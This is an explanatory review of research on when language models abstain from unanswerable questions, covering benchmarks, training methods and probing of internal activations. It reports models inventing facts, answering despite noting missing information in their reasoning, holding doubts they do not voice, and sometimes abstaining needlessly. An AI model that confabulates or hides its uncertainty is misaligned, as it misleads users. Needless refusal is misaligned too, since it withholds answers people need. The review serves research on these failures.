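The maths and science sets come from three tests that developers often use: GSM8K (school word problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and the mathematics parts of MMLU. The researchers picked problems that give context before the final question. They kept each original as an answerable item and made an unanswerable copy by deleting that context. For example, "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 to his sister. How many apples does he have left?" would become "How many apples does he have left?"

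Nobody could answer the shortened question, so the "unanswerable" label is reliable. The deletion makes the test fairly easy, because a model only has to detect that there are no numbers. A fourth set, Unanswerable Math Word Problems (UMWP), contains problems that other researchers had already altered.

Kirichenko and colleagues focus on abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Precision was generally high, so most abstentions were justified. The main problem was that models abstained too rarely.

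### Model size and the stages of post-training

The first results cover 20 models. Ten are finished models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the other ten are versions from earlier stages of training or versions trained to reason. GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall, but no model led on every dataset. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of known unknowns to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions.

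Average recall barely changed with model size across the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Changes on individual datasets may have cancelled out in this average, because the link between knowledge and abstention varied by dataset. On the shortened GSM8K problems, models that gave more right answers also abstained more. On FreshQA, which asks about recent events, such models abstained less, perhaps because they knew more outdated answers.

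Kirichenko and colleagues studied the effects of post-training using Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They started with a Llama 3.1 model trained only to predict text, then trained it in the usual three stages: on example replies, on preferences between replies, and by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

Recall rose during the first two stages in most scenarios, but with underspecified context it dropped sharply in the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that few of the example replies were to questions with a missing detail. If so, the model learned from questions it could nearly always answer, and the remedy would be to add some that it can't.

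The final stage, reinforcement learning, lowered recall. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, since a program that checks answers gives no credit for "I don't know". Results for the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 were consistent with those for the 8-billion-parameter version.

### Reasoning training and longer reasoning

In their main test of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop appeared even in maths and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Training helped s1.1 solve more of the answerable problems, but when information was missing, it often invented some and carried on.

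Two pairs are a small sample. Both reasoning models also learned by imitating another model's written reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

A second experiment varied the length of s1.1's reasoning by interrupting it after 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forcing it to answer. With more tokens, accuracy rose, but recall stayed flat on the shortened GSM8K problems and fell on UMWP. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend.

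Changing the "reasoning effort" setting on OpenAI's o1 produced mixed results, and OpenAI does not disclose how the setting works. The evidence that longer reasoning does harm therefore comes from two open models, both from early 2025.

These scores count only the final answer, even if the model expressed doubt in its reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that described when not to answer. It raised recall for both plain and reasoning models with little loss of precision. They doubt that a prompt can fix a basic inability to reason about uncertainty. But the gain suggests that some failures come from a habit of answering, which an instruction can change.

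### Whether the finding holds for newer models

For open models with both a plain and a reasoning version, the finding has mostly held up. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six such pairs, including versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1. It used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 based on QuestBench, which removes a single value from a school maths problem, a subtler change than deleting all the context. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so.

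Even with the warning, every reasoning model did worse at abstaining than at answering. The plain models did better at abstaining than at answering, mainly because of the results in four of the six pairs. Part of this difference must come from the reasoning models answering better, but the paper also reports that they tended to be worse at abstaining.

The researchers gave 24 similar questions to people and kept the data from 83 participants. People spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models' reasoning was probably longer on the unanswerable ones, even though it usually mentioned the missing information within the first quarter.

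The effect of extra reasoning is less consistent on other tests. It changed RefusalBench scores by less than one point, and on FireBench's overconfidence items it helped GPT-5.1 but not Kimi K2 or Qwen3.

BullshitBench asks questions that make no sense, such as how the font weight of an invoice affects a company's earnings, and counts how often a model clearly objects. According to Arena, a company that ranks AI models, more reasoning did not reliably help models detect the nonsense, and in several model families it made them worse at it. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, gives second-hand figures that show a small drop for GPT-5.4, which objected to 48% of the questions with reasoning off and 42% at the maximum setting.

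Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the following recall scores for some leading models on three parts of AbstentionBench (*Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, 2026; *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, 2026; *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*, 2026).

| Questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered maths problems (UMWP) | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
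| False premises (QAQA) | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Outdated knowledge (FreshQA) | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |

The figures probably come from *TIAR* (2026), a paper on training models to abstain. It used the AbstentionBench grader and limited replies to 4,096 tokens. The samples seem tiny. All the maths scores are consistent with a set of 53 unanswerable questions, which would put GPT-5.2 ahead by three questions. The false-premise scores are consistent with a set of 27 questions.

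The gaps on FreshQA are too wide to be chance, but they may reflect how recent each model's training data is rather than how well it abstains. AbstentionBench counts a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the answer changed after the models' training. If the labels date from 2025, a newer model may know the current answer and be marked down for giving it. Gemini 3 had the lowest recall on FreshQA and the highest accuracy, at 81.8%, which fits this explanation.

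These models still answered about a third of the unanswerable maths problems a year after AbstentionBench drew attention to the failure. People outside the companies can't tell how much of this is due to reasoning training, because they don't have versions of the same models without it.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36–49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. The researchers then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. Every model abstained more often, but the increase was 11.1 percentage points at most, and only two of the eight increases were statistically significant.

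ChatGPT Astra, which had the largest increase, abstained on 63% of the answerable questions and about 74% of the unanswerable ones. If there were equal numbers of each, only 54% of its abstentions would be correct, so its high abstention rate is weak evidence that it detected missing answers.

### Blaming the question or admitting a limit

A model that abstains should ideally say whether the question lacks a detail or the model lacks the knowledge. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built UA-Bench to test whether models can tell these cases apart. For each of more than 3,500 questions, the model must answer, write "Data Uncertain" if the question has no definite answer, or write "Model Uncertain" if there is an answer but the model can't determine it.

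The unanswerable questions have fixed labels, but whether "Model Uncertain" is correct depends on the model being tested. The benchmark therefore treats it as the right response to any answerable question the model fails.

Ren and colleagues compute an F1 score for each label and average the two. For "Data Uncertain", recall R is the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels correctly. The false-label rate f is the share of its failed answerable questions that wrongly get the same label. Precision is R / (R + f), so the F1 score simplifies to

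F1 = 2R / (1 + R + f)

As with abstention F1, a model that wrote "Data Uncertain" for everything would score 67% on that label, and it would score zero on "Model Uncertain". Scores around 70% on "Data Uncertain", which are common in the results, are therefore not impressive by themselves.

The table compares the plain and thinking versions of five Qwen3 models. "Attribution" is the average of the two F1 scores.

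| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: attribution | Knowledge: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.0 → 35.6 | 36.4 → 25.6 | 32.3 → 35.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.3 → 35.5 | 45.9 → 35.8 | 37.6 → 38.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.9 → 77.7 | 48.8 → 33.0 | 36.9 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.4 → 80.4 | 64.5 → 48.9 | 64.6 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 78.9 → 80.0 | 77.6 → 34.1 | 63.2 → 54.2 |

In Ren and colleagues' results, thinking lowered attribution on maths in all five pairs but raised it on general-knowledge questions in four of them. The harm therefore seems to be concentrated in maths, where reasoning models get much of their training, although Ren and colleagues conclude more broadly that thinking often harms attribution.

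The largest drop is in Qwen3 235B, whose "Model Uncertain" score on maths fell from 84.8% to 0.0%. Its "Data Uncertain" score was 68.1%. A model that labels every question it fails to answer as unanswerable would get almost the same two scores. The scores don't prove that Qwen3 did this, because a model could also score 68% on "Data Uncertain" by labelling 52% of the unanswerable questions correctly and making no false labels. Thinking does not always have this effect. GPT-5 mini, a reasoning model, had the highest "Model Uncertain" score on maths, at 89.5%.

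There are other reasons for caution. A thinking model solves more problems, so its "Model Uncertain" score is based on a different and probably harder set of failed problems. The 4B thinking model got only half as many maths problems right as its plain version, which suggests something went wrong in the run. The answerable maths problems are at olympiad level, while the unanswerable ones are altered versions of easier problems, so a model could partly tell them apart by difficulty.

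Models confused the two labels in both directions. One question asks what phrase someone removed from Wikipedia's article on dragons on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer, but models that couldn't give it tended to call the question vague. In another problem, Marissa makes three quarters as much chocolate in one hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the question is how much they make together in a day. This can't be solved because the problem gives no quantity for either person, but models often treated the failure as a limit of their own ability.

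### Teaching abstention, then restoring instructions

Training models on unanswerable questions can teach them to abstain, but it can also make them abstain on everything. In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) tried to avoid this with a two-stage method called US-Tuning.

In the first stage, the model is given a question and a passage and writes only "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The insufficient passages are close to the subject but have, for example, the wrong date. In the second stage, the model trains on 300 questions whose passages contain the answer. The prompt tells it to write "Not Provided" if the passage is insufficient, and adds a second instruction, such as one about the answer's tense or length. GPT-4 wrote the example answers for this stage, checking each one against the instructions and rewriting it until it complied.

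Ordinary training on answerable questions inadvertently teaches the model to ignore the sentence about "Not Provided", because that sentence never applies. The extra instruction is meant to keep the model attending to the whole prompt, because following it does change the answer.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 show what each stage did.

| Training | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: abstained |
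|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| First stage only | 52.4% | 84.4% |
| First stage, then ordinary practice questions | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| Both stages | 79.7% | 93.0% |

After training on the ordinary practice questions, the model abstained on only 20.9% of the unanswerable questions. When its only task was to judge whether there was enough information to answer, it was still 66.7% accurate, so it had kept much of the skill but often didn't use it when asked for an answer.

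With both stages, needless abstention rose from 12.2% to 18.9%, but accuracy didn't fall because wrong answers dropped from 8.5% to 1.4%. For Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, needless abstention rose by less than one point, but gains on unanswerable questions were also smaller, at 12 and 7 points.

These are old models, and the test questions came from the same dataset as the first training stage, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Gemma 3 12B, a newer model, had a larger drop on answerable questions, from 94.2% to 84.7%, while its score on unanswerable questions rose from 57.4% to 79.9%.

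### Training on a single question

If models fail to abstain mainly out of habit, very little training should be enough to change them. In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) trained Qwen3 models on one problem, which was to find the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem doesn't include the initial rate.

The method needs no answer key. The model writes 32 attempts at a question. A frozen copy is given a two-sentence instruction to abstain if the question is unanswerable. The copy then assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in those attempts. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's, so that it behaves as if it had been given the instruction. Li and Gu repeated this ten times. The table gives the results for Qwen3 4B.

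| Version | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: right | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 mixed questions | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the payphone problem made the model more cautious than the copy it was imitating, but lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points. The increase in caution depended on the problem omitting the initial rate. When Li and Gu put the rate back and repeated the training, the model abstained on only 45.8% of the unanswerable test questions, slightly less than before any training.

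The choice of problem also matters a lot. The researchers tried six other unanswerable problems, and two of them produced almost no gain. They propose choosing a problem by how much the model and its instructed copy differ on it at the start. The payphone problem ranked only 541st of 599 by this measure but gave better results than the two that ranked highest. It may have been a lucky choice, so a developer who picks one problem should expect a smaller gain.

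### Rewarding a model for declining

Reinforcement learning on answerable problems probably caused some of this damage, and Ren and colleagues tested that directly with the plain version of Qwen3 4B. Ordinary reinforcement learning cut the model's "Data Uncertain" score on maths, which measures its ability to recognise defective questions, from 68.6% to 21.4%, while accuracy rose by only 0.4 points.

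They then tried a different mix of training problems, all mathematical. Some were originals, some had a condition removed, and some were rewritten to be too hard for the model. A right answer or correct label earned 1 point, "Model Uncertain" on a problem the model couldn't solve earned 0, and anything else lost 1. On ordinary problems, this scoring works like the net score.

With this training, the average attribution score on maths rose from 45.9% to 61.0% for the 4B model and from 33.0% to 63.5% for the thinking version of Qwen3 8B. Their scores on general knowledge also rose, by 7 and 14.5 points respectively, although the training included no general-knowledge questions. Accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly for both models, so they gave no fewer right answers overall, even if they sometimes abstained needlessly.

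In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler reward that gives 1 for a right answer, c for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so c works as a confidence threshold.

In practice, training with this reward often failed. A model learns only from the replies it produces, so once it abstains almost every time, it gives too few right answers to learn to answer again. In a maze task with a safe exit, an agent trained with one standard method always took the exit at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards.

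Arora and colleagues therefore maximised a different quantity,

(1 − c) log p(right) + c log(1 − p(wrong))

The first term falls without limit as right answers disappear, so the model always has an incentive to keep trying. If the model solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, and s is below c, the formula is highest when the model attempts the problem with probability (1 − c) / (1 − s). When c = 0.8 and s = 0.1, the model would still attempt the problem about 22% of the time, enough to find some right answers and learn from them.

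On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of the original replies were right, so the model lost at least one in seven of its right answers. It also abstained on more than 70% of the problems. That is sensible for a model this weak at AIME, but the result doesn't show how many right answers a stronger model would lose.

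Tsvilodub and colleagues instead rewarded models for stopping once they had noticed a gap. Their reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × waste

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and "waste" is the share of the reasoning that comes after the first sentence to mention missing information. Suppose that a model notices the gap in sentence 5. If it continues to sentence 20 and then abstains, it earns 0.625. If it stops at sentence 6 and abstains, it earns about 0.92. If it continues to sentence 20 and then guesses, it earns 0.125.

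This training raised abstention recall by 17.5 points on average across four small models, lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 3 points and shortened the reasoning by 44%. A reward for correctness alone also improved recall and lowered accuracy by only 2 points. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and including them may have mattered more than the design of the reward.

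Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, used a method that requires no training. It samples ten answers from a model, shows them to the same model, and asks it to answer, abstain or ask the user a clarifying question. Conflicting facts among the samples suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, while different readings of the question suggest that the question is ambiguous. With one version of the prompt, Qwen3 14B's accuracy rose from 40.1% to 63.8%, but this excludes questions on which the model abstained, so needless abstention isn't penalized. The models still had trouble telling when to clarify from when to abstain, much like those in UA-Bench.

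### Evidence that is insufficient in different ways

With all these methods, the model decides once whether to answer, but a doctor or an agent can often gather more evidence first. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) trained models to judge whether the evidence they have is enough. They made several versions of each medical case and each question about a Wikipedia article, with different pieces of evidence in each version.

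In a method called SuffiCE, a model answered every version ten times, and the share of right answers became the training target. In a separate prompt, the model then chose between A, to answer now, and S, to seek more information. Its confidence was the probability it gave to A relative to S, and training moved that probability towards the target. SuffiCE does not label a passage as sufficient or insufficient in itself, because a model that already knows part of the answer needs less evidence.

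Ordinary calibration would not be enough for this purpose, because a model could be calibrated on average and still report the same confidence whether or not it was given a crucial paragraph.

Before training, models tended to become more confident as they were given more paragraphs, even when they still lacked a fact they needed. Some of the Wikipedia questions require three facts in a row, such as a book's author, the author's birthplace and the year that town was founded. With only the first two paragraphs, the model's confidence before training was 71%, but it got 6% of these questions right. After training, its confidence was 16%, and it rose only when the last paragraph was added.

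Li and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 and three Qwen models. Training cut the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and the success rate, by 20–60%. They also had the model answer only the half of the questions with the highest confidence. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 74.0% on exam-style medical cases, and from 89.9% to 95.5% on real emergency admissions with four possible diagnoses.

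They give no rate of needless abstention, but it can be estimated from the figures for the emergency cases. The four models were right 81–83% of the time across all test cases. If the answers in the more confident half were right 95.5% of the time, about two thirds of the withheld answers would have been right too. A hospital would presumably accept less confident answers so that the models answered more than half the cases, or order more tests for the doubtful half.

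The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict Kimi K2.6's success rates without showing it any of Kimi's answers. On all three datasets, its Brier score was at least as good as that of Kimi's trained estimates of itself. Much of the skill in predicting success may therefore come from reading the evidence rather than from a model's private knowledge of its own abilities.

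## What models register internally but do not say

A model that gives a definite answer to an unanswerable question may not have detected the problem, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Suppose a model answers "Dana Whitlock" when asked for the retiring chief executive in the Marlow notice. If the model didn't register that the name was missing, its reading comprehension has to improve. If it did, a different prompt or a little training may be enough, as with the model that Li and Gu trained on a single payphone problem.

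Researchers can investigate what a model registers but does not say in three ways. They can read the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. They can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, to predict whether a question is answerable. They can also alter the activations while the model runs and see whether it abstains more or less often. Altering activations gives the best evidence that a signal affects the reply, because a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

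### Doubt in the written reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues observed in AbstentionBench that reasoning models could express doubt in their reasoning and still give a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined this in five open reasoning models, using maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition. The prompt told the models to write "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

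The models often neither abstained nor invented an answer, but kept reworking the problem until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues call this cognitive fixation. DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 8B abstained on 16.9% of the unsolvable test problems, invented an answer to 27.8%, and never finished the other 55.3%. On easier school problems, all five models invented answers more often than they ran out of tokens.

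To test whether the models had recognised the flaw, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at each "wait" or paragraph break and asked for a final answer. In more than half of the unfinished cases, the model could then abstain correctly. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason, even when they had originally invented an answer.

This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Asking a model why a problem is unanswerable reveals that the problem is flawed, so a correct explanation doesn't show that the model had already found the flaw. Repeated interruptions also give a model many chances to write "I don't know", and models apparently did so even on some solvable problems. When Liu and colleagues pushed models to abstain after any such reply, accuracy on solvable problems fell by about 1 to 6 percentage points.

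Reasoning that contains no doubt is also hard to interpret, because models don't write down everything that affects their answers. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) cites earlier research that found reasoning models rarely mention hints that influenced them.

### What probes find

Liu and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, usually ending above 80%. But a probe that reads activations late in the reasoning may be detecting only doubts that the model has already written down, not ones it left unsaid.

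Xiros and colleagues tried to separate what a model registers internally from what it writes. In seven models, they trained one probe to predict whether a maths problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model's written reasoning treated it as solvable. The first probe had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.87 and the second 0.83 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. A hint in the prompt that the problem might be unsolvable changed only the second probe's prediction in 19–55% of cases and only the first probe's in 7–18%. They conclude that invented answers mainly reflect a change in what the model writes, while its internal assessment stays much the same.

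Part of this result follows from the method. All the problems in the comparison were unsolvable, and the second probe had been trained to tell abstentions from invented answers, so it was bound to separate them better than the first. The first probe's score of 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B is also consistent with the model missing the flaw in many cases.

If a model does register the flaw, the signal may be too weak or too late to stop it from answering. Liu and colleagues found that models gave "I don't know" a lower probability when they failed to abstain. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes an example in which Qwen 3.5 4B's signal to abstain arose too late to reverse its commitment to answering.

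Liu and colleagues therefore used their probe to decide when to intervene. When it indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted an instruction that forbade assumptions and told the model to write "I don't know" if anything was missing. The system also cut the reasoning short. The table shows the percentages before and after the intervention.

| Model | Unsolvable: abstained | Unsolvable: invented an answer | Solvable: right |
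|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 27.8 → 15.7 | 61.9 → 60.9 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 25.0 → 14.8 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 36.9 → 74.3 | 25.0 → 15.9 | 70.4 → 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 16.6 → 12.4 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 17.9 → 9.5 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

The instruction mattered more than the early stop. Stopping early without the instruction made the Llama model invent answers more often than before, on 33.4% of the unsolvable problems. The gains are large for a method that leaves the model unchanged. However, the inserted text mentions signs of missing information, so the model is partly acting on the probe's finding rather than on its own uncertainty.

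### How a familiar name leads to an invented fact

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a different kind of failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features led to a given word in the reply.

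When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. The tracing showed that a group of "can't answer" features led to this reply. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model declines by default. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model replied "Basketball" because features linked to known names and answers suppressed the "can't answer" group.

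Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes produced words suggesting uncertainty. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) had already found similar signals for known and unknown names in *Do I Know This Entity?*. Altering these signals could make a model refuse questions about people whose names it recognized or invent facts about people whose names it didn't.

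The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made the model decline. When asked about the less famous Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it declined without any intervention.

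In the Karpathy case, the familiar name weakened the signal that would have led the model to decline, so the model was not hiding ignorance it had recognised. The same effect could explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested guessed more often about obscure real papers than about invented ones.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Their changes had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and switching on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. Their tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

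### Models that never learned to decline

Models seem to learn to decline to answer during post-training. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball".

Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, studied models with no instruction training. They trained a small one, with 318 million parameters, entirely on Classical Chinese texts. They measured its perplexity, which is higher for text the model rates as less likely, on 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 that combined a real event with an invented action, such as the poet Su Shi passing the imperial examination and presenting the art of flying. Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixed ones.

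The model's replies showed no matching rise in doubt. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of replies to familiar ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a convention in the training texts, where ministers humbly profess ignorance before giving a detailed answer. The difference comes from seven snapshots of one training run, so they call it only suggestive.

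Chen and colleagues also tested seven English and Japanese models with up to 1.56 billion parameters. Invented history was less predictable than real history for five of the seven, but none expressed more doubt about unfamiliar questions. They conclude that models need explicit training to say "I don't know".

The experiment supports this for small models, but "internal knowledge" overstates what it measured. High perplexity shows that a sequence of words is unusual, and a description of a true but surprising event would also have high perplexity.

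### Whether confidence causes abstention

In instruction-trained models, internal confidence seems to influence whether they abstain. GPT-4o tended to skip the questions on which Kumaran and colleagues had measured low confidence, even when the prompt stated no confidence threshold. That prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

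To test whether internal confidence affects how often Gemma 3 27B abstains, the researchers altered the model's activations. They took its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the new questions without this change, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence.

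Kumaran and colleagues selected the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of abstaining. The difference between the two sets may therefore partly reflect a tendency to answer, which would make its effect on abstention less surprising. The experiment also does not show that the model's confidence was well founded. A probe of the activations just before the answer could predict whether Gemma would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59.

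*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) reports that changing a model's activations to push it towards "unknown" has much less effect when the model is confident in its wrong answer. On questions the models had answered wrongly but with uncertainty, the change raised abstention by 44 points for Llama, 30 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. On those they had answered wrongly with confidence, it raised abstention by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Confident wrong answers seem to involve little doubt for the intervention to strengthen, so most are probably not cases of a model noticing its doubt and answering anyway.

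### How much stays hidden

The internal signals would matter less if the model's replies gave the same information. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) compares four places to look for uncertainty: the updates made by individual parts of the network, the combined activations, the probabilities of the next token, and the meanings of the replies. Each step from one to the next can lose information. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different tokens with the same meaning.

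The researchers trained classifiers at each point to predict whether an answer was right, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. Comparing the meanings of 20 sampled answers worked well by itself. Adding token probabilities and activations raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.043, and activations helped most with confident errors. For ordinary factual questions, a user can therefore get most of the available evidence about correctness by asking repeatedly, but not from a single reply.

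It may be harder to judge from a model's output alone whether a question should be answered at all. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. Two measures based on the probabilities of a single reply identified the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for probes of the models' internal activations.

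Those high scores are misleading. A classifier given only the words of the question, with no access to any model, scored 0.87. SelfAware's unanswerable questions differ in subject and vocabulary from the answerable ones, so a probe can do well by detecting that a question sounds philosophical.

Wagner therefore repeated the test on real Reddit questions, some of which rested on a false premise. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the words alone. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.67 at best. The probes still detected some information that the models' answers did not reveal, but much less than the first test suggested.

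Models prompted to check premises challenged sound ones as well as false ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe detected a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified, even though the probe's signal was modest.

A probe trained on one kind of question loses accuracy on another. Wagner's probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.65 to 0.70 on the Reddit questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which probes for errors did not transfer reliably across ten tasks. Researchers also have to train a new probe for each model, because the same position in two networks may not represent the same thing.

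Only the developer of a closed model can examine its activations. These researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku and a number of open models, most of which had fewer than 35 billion parameters. Their experiments don't show whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra registers doubts that it doesn't express.
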